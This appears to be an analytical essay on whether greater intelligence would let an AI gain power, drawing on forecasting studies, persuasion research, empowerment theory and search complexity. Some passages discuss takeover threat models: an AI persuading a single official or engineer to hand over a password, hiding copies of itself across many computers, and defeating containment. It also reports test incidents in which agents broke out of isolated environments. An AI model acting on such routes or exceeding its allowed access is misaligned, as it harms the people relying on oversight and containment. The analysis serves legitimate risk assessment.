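Every group of leaders earns more but scores lower than every group of professionals. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies are choosing the wrong people, given how much companies pay them.

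But leaders would come from the top 0.1% in intelligence only if nothing else mattered. Suppose companies choose the best one person in a thousand, judged by the sum of 16 unrelated, equally weighted traits, one of which is intelligence. The people chosen will be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in their total score but only 3.4/√16, or about 0.85, above average in intelligence, which is similar to the heads of large Swedish firms. Yet intelligence doesn't have diminishing returns in this example, because each extra point improves a leader as much as the last.

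The example partly supports Barak and Edelman, since intelligence is only one of 16 traits that matter. Among human candidates, who differ from one another by a few standard deviations, the other 15 usually determine who gets the job. An AI could exceed that range. In the same example, a candidate with intelligence 20 standard deviations above the mean and average scores on everything else would be 5 standard deviations above average overall, ahead of nearly everyone the companies chose. This assumes that returns to intelligence stay constant that far out, which is unknown and can't be learned from data on Swedish men.

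The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, which conflicts with Barak and Edelman's argument. They count a decision as longer-range if it involves more people as well as more time, so running a large firm should reward intelligence less than running a small one. Large firms may attract abler people just because they pay more. If so, pay is also a poor guide to what the job requires, and Barak and Edelman relied on pay when they dismissed the idea that companies choose badly.

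AI Impacts proposes a corrected version of the argument, in which unpredictability reduces the benefit of each further unit of intelligence. The best possible performance is still hard to reach, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult. If companies have to trade intelligence against something like charisma, the lower benefit would be enough to explain the Swedish scores. On this version, an AI's advantage in long-range strategy is smaller than one might expect, but the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero.

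Barak has since changed his emphasis. He is a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Even a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. Barak concludes that the model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". In 2022 he and Edelman had accepted that such a system might be built but denied that it would have much of an advantage. The proof shows that a machine can keep a very long chain of reasoning on course. It doesn't refute the 2022 argument, because mathematicians can check a proof on its own merits, which makes it a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition.

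In the same essay, Barak makes the larger concession that a player with a significant intelligence advantage could predict its opponent's strategy, except for any random choices, and might have strategies the opponent doesn't know about. He still thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out. His main reason now is that current models fail by misreading instructions or cutting corners, not by secretly pursuing goals of their own. In a comment on LessWrong, he says this could change if models began to behave in ways that only persistent goals could explain, with the same goals appearing whatever task the model was doing. Because his reason concerns AI systems' goals, it would offer no reassurance if a system with bad goals did appear.

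### Where experience teaches

Intelligence is of little use without something to learn from. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experts make quick decisions, tried to agree on when to trust an expert's intuition. As Sotala describes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, they concluded that it can be trusted when the expert has had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, in a *high-validity environment*, one with "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events".

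Medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity by this standard, but the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events have almost none. An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau found much the same divide among professions. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a new problem each time and may never find out.

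A high-validity environment can still be highly uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, which reward skill because good moves reliably improve the odds. A poker player who wins 55% of hands at even stakes has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 hands and a 99.9% chance after 1,000, even though nobody can foresee the cards. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't show that skill is of little use. In politics, though, the highest-stakes decisions are rare. A government may fight one major war in a generation, so a small advantage in judgement has few chances to add up. It adds up faster over the thousands of minor negotiations and appointments in between.

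Slow feedback also makes it hard to train an AI. Barak and Edelman point out that if a system is rewarded only after a long series of actions, each of which could lead to a dead end, its chance of learning anything useful falls exponentially with the length of the series. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 36% of attempts get through 20 steps and about 0.6% get through 100. The chess program AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move, which a government cannot do.

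Sotala agrees that some things cannot be learned, but argues that an environment's validity depends partly on who is observing it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and found usable cues. Individual behaviour may be becoming more predictable in the same way. By 2015, a program that inferred people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" was already slightly more accurate than their friends' assessments. Where validity is low because nobody has noticed the cues yet, a more capable agent may find them, but greater capability won't help where there are no cues.

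### Long-range politics and the superforecasters

Tetlock's research supports both sides of this argument. In his first large study, he collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. After 15 years, highly educated specialists had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts. To show how much can depend on chance, they imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

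This result fits Barak and Edelman's curve well, but it compares people only with other people. If everyone in a study does badly, the task may be impossible, or it may need an ability that none of them has.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked about more specific, nearer-term events, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union by June 2012. The best participants, whom he called superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Tetlock measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On the version he used, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and 0.07 by the end of the second year.

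Superforecasters could also predict further ahead. According to Sotala, their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a wider gap, citing a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues: superforecasters were as accurate at 300 days as ordinary forecasters were at 60. In a simple chaotic system, tripling the horizon would require cubing the precision of the starting data. The superforecasters achieved their longer horizon mostly with public news and a few hours' work a day. So a good part of the ordinary participants' error probably came from poor reasoning, which a better reasoner can fix.

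One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to estimate how likely it was that tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed several ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Arafat's Palestinian enemies and deliberate contamination after his death. Each route made a positive result more likely. The work was slow and most people would have stopped sooner, though none of it required knowledge of the distant future.

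Sotala thinks a machine could take mental simulation much further. Klein found that people's simulations usually handle about three causes and six steps, while a computer can handle thousands. But each added cause brings its own error, so a larger model isn't always better. In one of Klein's cases, a professor used just three factors to forecast fairly well how Poland's economy would react to the move to a market system. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he thought the government would be more ruthless about closing unproductive plants. He needed a better guess about what a group of politicians would do, which extra computing power might not have given him.

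Three hundred days is also far short of the horizons in Tetlock's first study. The longest recent test is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 2022 forecasts by superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters' general skill and the experts' specialist knowledge produced equally accurate forecasts, though both groups may have fallen well short of the best possible score.

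An agent that fails to predict a shock may still do well afterwards. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner concede that superforecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the forecasters could have worked on the questions that followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. These questions often matter most to someone who wants influence, and whoever answers them first has more time to act.

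### Machines against the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI systems with a team of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

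| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to hundreds of entrants, an AI won a season for the first time in September 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville,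 2026), he says they are now close, though he also works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar evidence. Half its questions are generated from databases, such as series of economic figures, and half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had estimated that LLMs were about a year of progress behind and projected parity for November.

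In 2016, Sotala suggested how a machine might make forecasts, and Cassi's system works in much the same way. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and has several models make forecasts that another model combines. Startups have also found a way to get feedback without waiting for events to unfold. They give their systems only the news that was available on some past date, ask about events that followed, then change the instructions and run the same questions again. A human forecaster can't retry questions this way, because they would remember the outcomes. The method needs old questions whose outcomes weren't in the model's training data, and there are few of those for political events that take ten years to unfold.

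ForecastBench's human baseline is weak. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports two further objections from some superforecasters: many questions favour whoever has more data, and with so many AI entries, some will do well by luck.

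*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, found a more basic problem with the market questions, which is that forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their answer is due. On ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always answering 50% earns 50, repeating that price would score 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, both above what copying would earn, but neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 forecasters at once. Dominus reasonably argues that these two still deserve to be taken seriously, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began.

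These results provide little evidence about long horizons. The Metaculus contests run for a season, and ForecastBench's early rankings rely on questions that resolve within days. No published comparison breaks down AI scores by horizon in a way that would show where a better forecaster's advantage disappears. The systems that drew level in 2026 are also too new for anyone to have scored their five-year forecasts. Barak and Edelman's claim about the far end of the curve therefore remains untested for AI, though the middle of the curve looks much as they expected.

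### Is there a floor?

If AI systems reach the human level at forecasting and stop improving, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained forecasters already work close to the limit. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. The AI team's improvement on Metaculus between the spring and summer of 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, but two seasons are too few to establish a plateau. The Forecasting Research Institute says its benchmark still has room for systems to do better than superforecasters.

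Average Brier scores can't fall to zero when events are uncertain. Even a forecaster who knows an event's real probability p exactly will average p(1 − p) on the version of the score ForecastBench uses, where always guessing 50% earns 0.25. The lowest expected score is therefore 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.07 for an event with an 8% chance. The market prices in Dominus's data score 0.077 on the day forecasts are due. That number alone isn't enough to tell whether the market is nearly perfect on questions with a little real uncertainty or mediocre on questions that a better forecaster could answer with confidence.

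Three pieces of evidence suggest that the market's error, at least, is above the floor. On 57 questions from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. The market's score also improves from 0.084 to 0.077 when the price is ten days newer, so some of its error comes from news that hasn't arrived yet, and an agent with better sources could get some of that news sooner. Some AI developers have also made money by betting against market prices. According to Hindustan Times, the company FutureSearch earned 6% on $100,000 in about three months, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

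The second of those returns, about 55,000-fold, was the sixth-best in the history of Kalshi, the market where he placed the bets. It must owe a lot to luck, since thousands of other traders tried and didn't make the news. The 6% is more informative, but it may not last, since other traders are likely to copy a method that works.

On some questions, market forecasts may already be nearly as accurate as they can be. Dominus recounts that the Financial Times tested AI on predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and the AI matched the market but did not beat it. The newspaper took this as a sign that AI lacks the judgement to see where a market is wrong. But investors with billions at stake may have left very little room for anyone to improve on the market's forecasts.

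### Moving people instead of predicting them

An agent that wants influence can talk to people and try to change what they do, but AI Impacts argues that chaos limits this too. Small differences in the activity of neurons can grow large in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. A superintelligence therefore could not copy a person, try thousands of sentences on the copy and choose the one that works. AI Impacts thinks the limit on manipulation may be fairly low, although it had not yet done the obvious check of how far the most effective human brainwashing has gone.

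Barak and Edelman are sceptical because of everyday experience. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an intelligence advantage helps.

The brain argument rules out persuading people by simulating their neurons, but salespeople succeed without doing that. A persuader who sees the listener frown can drop one argument and try another. AI Impacts itself says that some behaviour is predictable even if the underlying brain activity is not. The overall effect of a message is also easier to predict across a large group. If a message raises the share of people who donate from 10% to 12%, a campaign that reaches a million people can count on about 20,000 extra donors without knowing who any of them will be.

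A person can usually get the bone from the dog by offering it a piece of meat, which requires both some understanding of dogs and the meat. Barak and Edelman are right that cleverness alone often fails, and an agent with something to offer is in a much better position.

We can't tell from either argument how much better a machine could be than the best human persuaders. A good test would compare how much money an AI raises with how much is raised by people who persuade for a living, such as professional canvassers. Donations are a better measure than survey answers because it costs nothing to tell a researcher that you have changed your mind.

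Suppose the AI got three times as many people to donate as the canvassers did. That could mean persuading three listeners in a hundred instead of one, or sixty instead of twenty, and these results would have very different consequences for politics. The AI might also have won by knowing more facts or being more patient, without understanding its listeners any better than the canvassers did. A machine can have more knowledge and patience than people long before it can predict what a person will do. Still, either result would mean that it is possible to be more persuasive than the canvassers were.

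### From one conversation to lasting power

An AI that can win a donation is still far from holding power, partly because opinions can drift back. Suppose a conversation raises someone's support for a policy by 4 points and half the effect fades each month. After six months, about 0.06 points are left. Repeating the conversation every month can hold the effect at up to 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 8 points, but only while the AI can reach the listener and the listener is willing to talk. Like the controller in the previous section, the AI has to keep acting to maintain its effect.

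In politics, people also hear from the other side. If two parties use equally persuasive systems, much of the effect may cancel out, and people may come to distrust any stranger who argues too well. Giving $5 to a charity after a conversation is a small decision that no organised group opposes, but changing someone's vote, or getting them to accept a new government, means competing with family, colleagues, party loyalties and years of habit.

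Political power also depends on positions that persuasion alone may not secure. A president can order an army to move because soldiers, courts and officials expect one another to obey. An AI that wins every argument still has to get many of these people to cooperate at once. Even if they all privately agree with it, each may refuse to act before seeing what the others do.

Some persuasion doesn't need to last, though. An official who signs a contract or an engineer who hands over a password may regret it the next day, when it is too late to undo. An AI seeking power would do better to target a few people with that kind of authority than to try to win over a whole electorate. We can't infer much about how these people would respond from average effects on ordinary listeners. These officials and engineers may be better trained to refuse, but the AI can try many of them, and it may need only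 one to agree.

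## Does a larger space of possible actions favour the more capable agent?

An AI that asks a thousand officials for help may succeed even if it can't predict how any one of them will answer. The number of options open to an agent can therefore matter as much as how predictable each option is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a large, irregular set of options favours the more capable side. In business or war, a superior mind may find moves that the weaker side never considered, but it can't do this at noughts and crosses, where the weaker player can consider every move.

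### Rich domains

A domain is *rich* for an agent if it has too many options, and they are too irregular, for the agent to search them all or to know in advance the limits of what they can achieve. Noughts and crosses is rich for a four-year-old but not for an adult. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × ... × 1 = 362,880 orders, and a few simple rules cover them all. Sometimes people can establish a limit without searching. Chemists haven't tried every possible reaction, but they know none will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions don't change the nuclei of atoms.

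In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, although the novice knows it won't knock the board over. Usually an agent is uncontainable because it is more capable than the people trying to predict it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves.

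An agent may also know facts that people don't. Yudkowsky imagines asking someone in the eleventh century how to cool a house. They might suggest running river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. The example shows that the best option can lie far outside what people expect, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because people in the age of air conditioning were not born with better brains. They had inherited centuries of experiments, factories and electricity, and an AI would need some equivalent of these.

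Yudkowsky also observes that an agent can be unpredictable while being less competent than the people watching it, if it searches options they would overlook. So an agent whose actions people can't foresee won't necessarily get what it wants. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that a problem counts as rich only if extra computing power leads to better solutions. If a problem has one good solution and all the other options are equally bad, nothing guides the search, and an advanced agent may do no better than a human.

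A simple model shows how a larger space of options can help the more capable agent. Suppose the options vary in quality at random, and a weak agent has time to examine 10 of them while a strong agent can examine 100. If only 10 options exist, both agents find the best one and tie. If there are 10,000, the strong agent finds the better option about 91% of the time, because the best of the 110 they examine is among its 100 with probability 100/110. This percentage doesn't measure how much better that option is, which depends on how widely the options differ and how much effort it takes to search them. The model also assumes that both agents can judge an option correctly by examining it.

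### Why a closed game is seldom closed

Noughts and crosses is a small domain only if the players can do nothing but make legal moves. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes "logical" chess from real-world chess. In logical chess, the board and the two players are the whole universe, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also annoy the opponent or offer to let them win future games. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees, drugging the opponent, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player who can only draw through legal moves could still win by paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

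The Arbital article argues that most things in the real world affect many other things, so an agent that seems to have few options may have many. But an effect is useful to an agent only if the agent can control it. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody can steer the Moon that way. The article concludes that people should assume at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as simple as reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof. The figure is a judgement. It is a sensible precaution for anyone designing a secure container, because a single overlooked option could defeat the design, but it is not an estimate of the chance that the AI gains power.

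The extra moves in real-world chess also don't automatically favour the better chess player. A program can't bribe a referee unless it can send messages and make payments, while its opponent can switch it off. A grandmaster would do much better against a gangster if both could only make legal chess moves. Once the game includes the outside world, the advantage goes to whoever has more money, allies and access, or is more willing to cheat. A highly capable AI might be good at acquiring money, allies and access, but that is a different skill from winning at chess.

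In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026) disclosed that AI agents had gained access to outside organisations' real systems during tests that were meant to be closed. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment, while Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open by mistake. These incidents show that the people who set up a test can be wrong about which actions it allows, but not that a capable agent can escape from any environment. Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, and saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Much of the time, its models thought the real systems were part of the exercise.

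### Measuring how much an agent can choose

A simple count of actions is not enough to compare options across environments. Counting does work in some games. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they noticed the value of "mobility", the number of moves a player has available. But several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out in *Empowerment* (2005). Someone can turn a page with either hand, but if all that matters is which page is showing, those two actions are one option.

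The three computer scientists proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which takes account of both problems. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what the agent will later observe:

E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is the action, or sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome when the action is unknown, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I(A; S), is the information that the action gives about the outcome. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions over the available actions, which engineers call channel capacity. It is measured in bits, and one bit is equivalent to a reliable choice between two outcomes.

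Suppose an agent has four actions, and each leads with certainty to a different outcome. If the agent chooses each action equally often, the uncertainty about the outcome is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits.

Now suppose each action reaches its intended outcome only 70% of the time and each of the other three outcomes 10% of the time. The uncertainty beforehand is still 2 bits. But someone who knows the action remains uncertain by

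H(S|A) = −0.7 log₂(0.7) − 3 × 0.1 log₂(0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

so empowerment falls to 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. Adding a thousand more actions with the same effects as the first four leaves it at 0.64, since they give the agent no new way to influence the outcome.

| Actions available | Empowerment in bits | Equivalent number of reliable options |
|---|---|---|
| 4, each certain to work | 2 | 4 |
| 4, each working 70% of the time | 0.64 | 1.6 |
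| The same 4 and 1,000 duplicates | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16, each working 40% of the time, with failures spread evenly over the other outcomes | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| 2, each certain to work | 1 | 2 |

The agent with sixteen unreliable actions has barely more influence over the outcome than the agent with four somewhat better ones, and less than an agent with two that always work. More options may therefore add very little influence if each new option is harder to control.

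Longer action sequences quickly become redundant because many of them lead to the same outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, describe an agent in a maze that can step north, south, east or west or stay where it is. On open ground, five moves allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but these end on only 61 different squares, which gives 5.9 bits of empowerment. Ten moves allow almost ten million sequences but only 221 final squares, or 7.8 bits. Doubling the number of moves therefore multiplies the number of sequences by about 3,000 but adds less than 2 bits of empowerment.

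Empowerment also depends on how predictable the effects of an agent's options are, not only on how many options it has. A pinball player who could only launch the ball would have close to zero empowerment over its position thirty bounces later, however many launch speeds were available. Salge and colleagues note that most calculations require the agent to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance, and that empowerment can be higher when the agent can respond to feedback.

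### What an environment allows and what an agent finds

The maximum in the formula assumes the best possible use of the available actions. Empowerment therefore describes what an agent's body, tools and surroundings allow, and it is the same for two agents that share these, even if one is far more intelligent. How much of it an agent can use depends on what the agent knows and can work out. Salge and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong because its model of the world is wrong.

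Someone who knows a safe's four-digit code can choose whether the safe opens, which is 1 bit of empowerment. A person without the code can enter the same 10,000 combinations, but as far as they know, each is equally likely to work, so their empowerment over the door is close to zero. Salge and colleagues report a proof that knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's average empowerment and never lowers it.

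A more capable burglar might guess that a keypad's four-digit code is the owner's birthday, notice which keys are worn, or persuade the owner to reveal it. These methods all depend on clues. If the owner chose the code at random and kept it secret, and the keys show no wear, even the most intelligent burglar has to try about 5,000 combinations on average, the same as anyone else. Yudkowsky compares this kind of problem to a peak in a flat valley, because wrong guesses give no hint of where the right one is. Many real options, such as a new drug or an untested military tactic, are less extreme but still hard to judge without trying them. The more capable agent's advantage then depends partly on how fast it can run the trials.

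At any given moment, greater capability helps an agent find more of what its environment allows, without changing what is possible there. Over a longer period, it can change that too. Klyubin and colleagues describe how an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a part of the world where its actions have more reliable effects, or by changing its sensors and actuators. A burglar who can't guess the code, for example, can buy a drill. An estimate of an AI's influence based on its present tools may therefore be too low, particularly if the AI can earn money or write its own software.

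Empowerment also differs from the ability to get what one wants. Suppose a prisoner has ten switches, each controlling a lamp. The switches can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of light, which amounts to 10 bits of empowerment. A single button that opens or closes the cell door gives only 1 bit, but a prisoner who wants to leave would prefer the button. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this kind of gap can be arbitrarily large. A system designed to maximise a person's empowerment could therefore give them huge influence over things that are irrelevant to every goal they might have.

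They compare empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each goal g on a list, let C(g) be the probability that the agent would achieve it if it tried. The agent's power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals, and an exponent ζ greater than 1 gives extra weight to reliable success. With ζ = 2, an agent that is certain to achieve either of two goals scores log₂(2) = 1. An agent with a 70% chance of achieving any one of four goals scores log₂(4 × 0.49) = 0.97, almost the same. The prisoner's lamps add nothing to the score if no goal on the list involves lamps. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that such measures were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about as often as a coin flip would. The size of an action space is therefore a poor guide to power unless one also knows which outcomes matter to the agent.

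### The weaker side has more options too

Both measures are harder to apply when several agents compete. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) observes that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. One difficulty is that a reliable option may stop working once a rival notices it.

More options can favour the less capable side. Suppose a fugitive picks one of several identical rooms at random and hides there without leaving traces, and a searcher has time to open five doors. With 10 rooms, the fugitive escapes half the time. With 1,000 rooms, the fugitive escapes 99.5% of the time, however intelligent the searcher is. The larger space helps the side that needs only one option the other has not covered, whichever side is more intelligent. An AI might be in the fugitive's position if it were hiding a copy of itself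 on one of millions of computers. But it would be in the searcher's position if it had to stop every group of people in the world from building a rival system.

Real fugitives leave traces, and a more capable searcher can make better use of them. In chess and the board game Go, too, a stronger player can recognise many good moves before making them, and the opponent can't easily cancel this advantage by playing at random. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of a superhuman Go player who beats the best human despite a two-stone handicap. It then suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might likewise defeat the world's combined armed forces, given a machine for making proteins and a 72-hour head start. The Go example makes it plausible that skill can compensate for a material disadvantage, but we can't infer from it how large a disadvantage, because a Go player faces one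 opponent on a fixed board and can test strategies in millions of practice games.

The weaker side can also try to make the domain smaller. A bank that requires two signatures for large transfers removes many of the ways one dishonest employee could steal from it, even if the managers couldn't have listed them all. Some AI researchers have similarly proposed restricting the possible answers of an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, so severely that none could be used to manipulate anyone. According to Arbital, a central difficulty is that the designers have to restrict the answers enough and also know that they have done so. The restriction also makes the AI less useful. An AI that can only report whether a theorem has a proof is much easier to contain than one that can write a business plan, but it would be of little use in running a company.

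## Does the cost of searching make extra intelligence nearly worthless?

An agent with many options still has to find the good ones, and the computation this takes can grow much faster than computers improve. Some sceptics about superintelligence argue that each further improvement in a plan takes so much more computation than the last that even a far more capable machine would end up with plans only slightly better than ours.

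### Why looking further ahead costs so much

Suppose an agent chooses among b options at every step and plans d steps ahead. It has b^d possible plans, so an agent that can examine N plans can look ahead

d = log N / log b

steps. Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of computing power, just as the length of a forecast in a simple chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision.

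A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a full search look only log(1,000)/log(35) ≈ 1.9 half-moves (moves by one side) further ahead.

Chess programs do better than this by pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering another. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing, it can drop the move without looking at the other 34 replies. This kind of pruning never changes the program's choice. If the program always examined the best moves first, it would need to look at only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions, and a thousandfold increase in computing power would let it search about 3.9 half-moves deeper.

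| Half-moves ahead | Positions in a full search | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 105 million |
| 20 | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |

At a billion positions a second, a full search ten half-moves deep takes about a month, while the ideal pruned search takes a tenth of a second. No program achieves the ideal, because that would require identifying the best moves before searching for them.

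### What makes a problem NP-hard

Brute-force search in chess takes a lot of computation, but clever methods help a great deal. For a large family of problems, computer scientists suspect that no method, however clever, is fast in every case.

The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. But anyone can check a claim that a particular trip is shorter than 1,000 km by adding up its distances. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which people can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. If n rises from 50 to 100, n³ grows eightfold, while 2^n grows about a million billion times.

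A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast general method for solving it could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This open question is called P versus NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly.

### Naam's argument against a sudden takeoff

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one in less time, until intelligence shoots up within moments. He argues that interesting problems rarely get easier in proportion to the effort spent on them. Chemists have simulated molecules since the 1950s, and the work is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power. An exact simulation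 requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much work when the number of particles doubles.

He then supposes that designing a mind is similar, so that the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, since √2 ≈ 1.41. The next gain would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that the successors levelled off at twice the original AI's intelligence. In an earlier version, which Gwern quotes, the first successor was only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Gwern objected that the AI could do better by copying itself.

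The corrected version still depends on a hidden assumption. Each AI gets the same fixed amount of time and hardware, and starts the design from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI builds on the research done before it. Let I be the AI's intelligence, measured by how much research it does per unit of hardware each year, let C be the amount of hardware, and let W be all the research done so far. Squared difficulty means that I = √W, and research accumulates at the rate I × C, so

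dI/dt = (1/2√W) × (dW/dt) = (1/2I) × (I × C) = C/2

With fixed hardware, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If hardware grows tenfold a year, intelligence eventually does too. Naam's pessimism is better founded if the difficulty grows exponentially, because progress on fixed hardware then keeps slowing.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) found that intelligence grows linearly in a similar model, where a system becomes harder to improve in proportion to its intelligence. Benthall suggests that improvement could get harder because a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one. Linear growth would rule out an intelligence explosion, but given enough time it could still take AI far beyond human ability.

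Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This feedback has not produced a takeoff, but it helped computing power double at a roughly constant rate for decades, even though each generation of chips was harder to design than the last.

### From hard problems to small effects

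Gwern sets out a broader argument of this kind as a chain of premises:

- Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
- Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
- The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
- Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
- Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, even when many AIs earn them.

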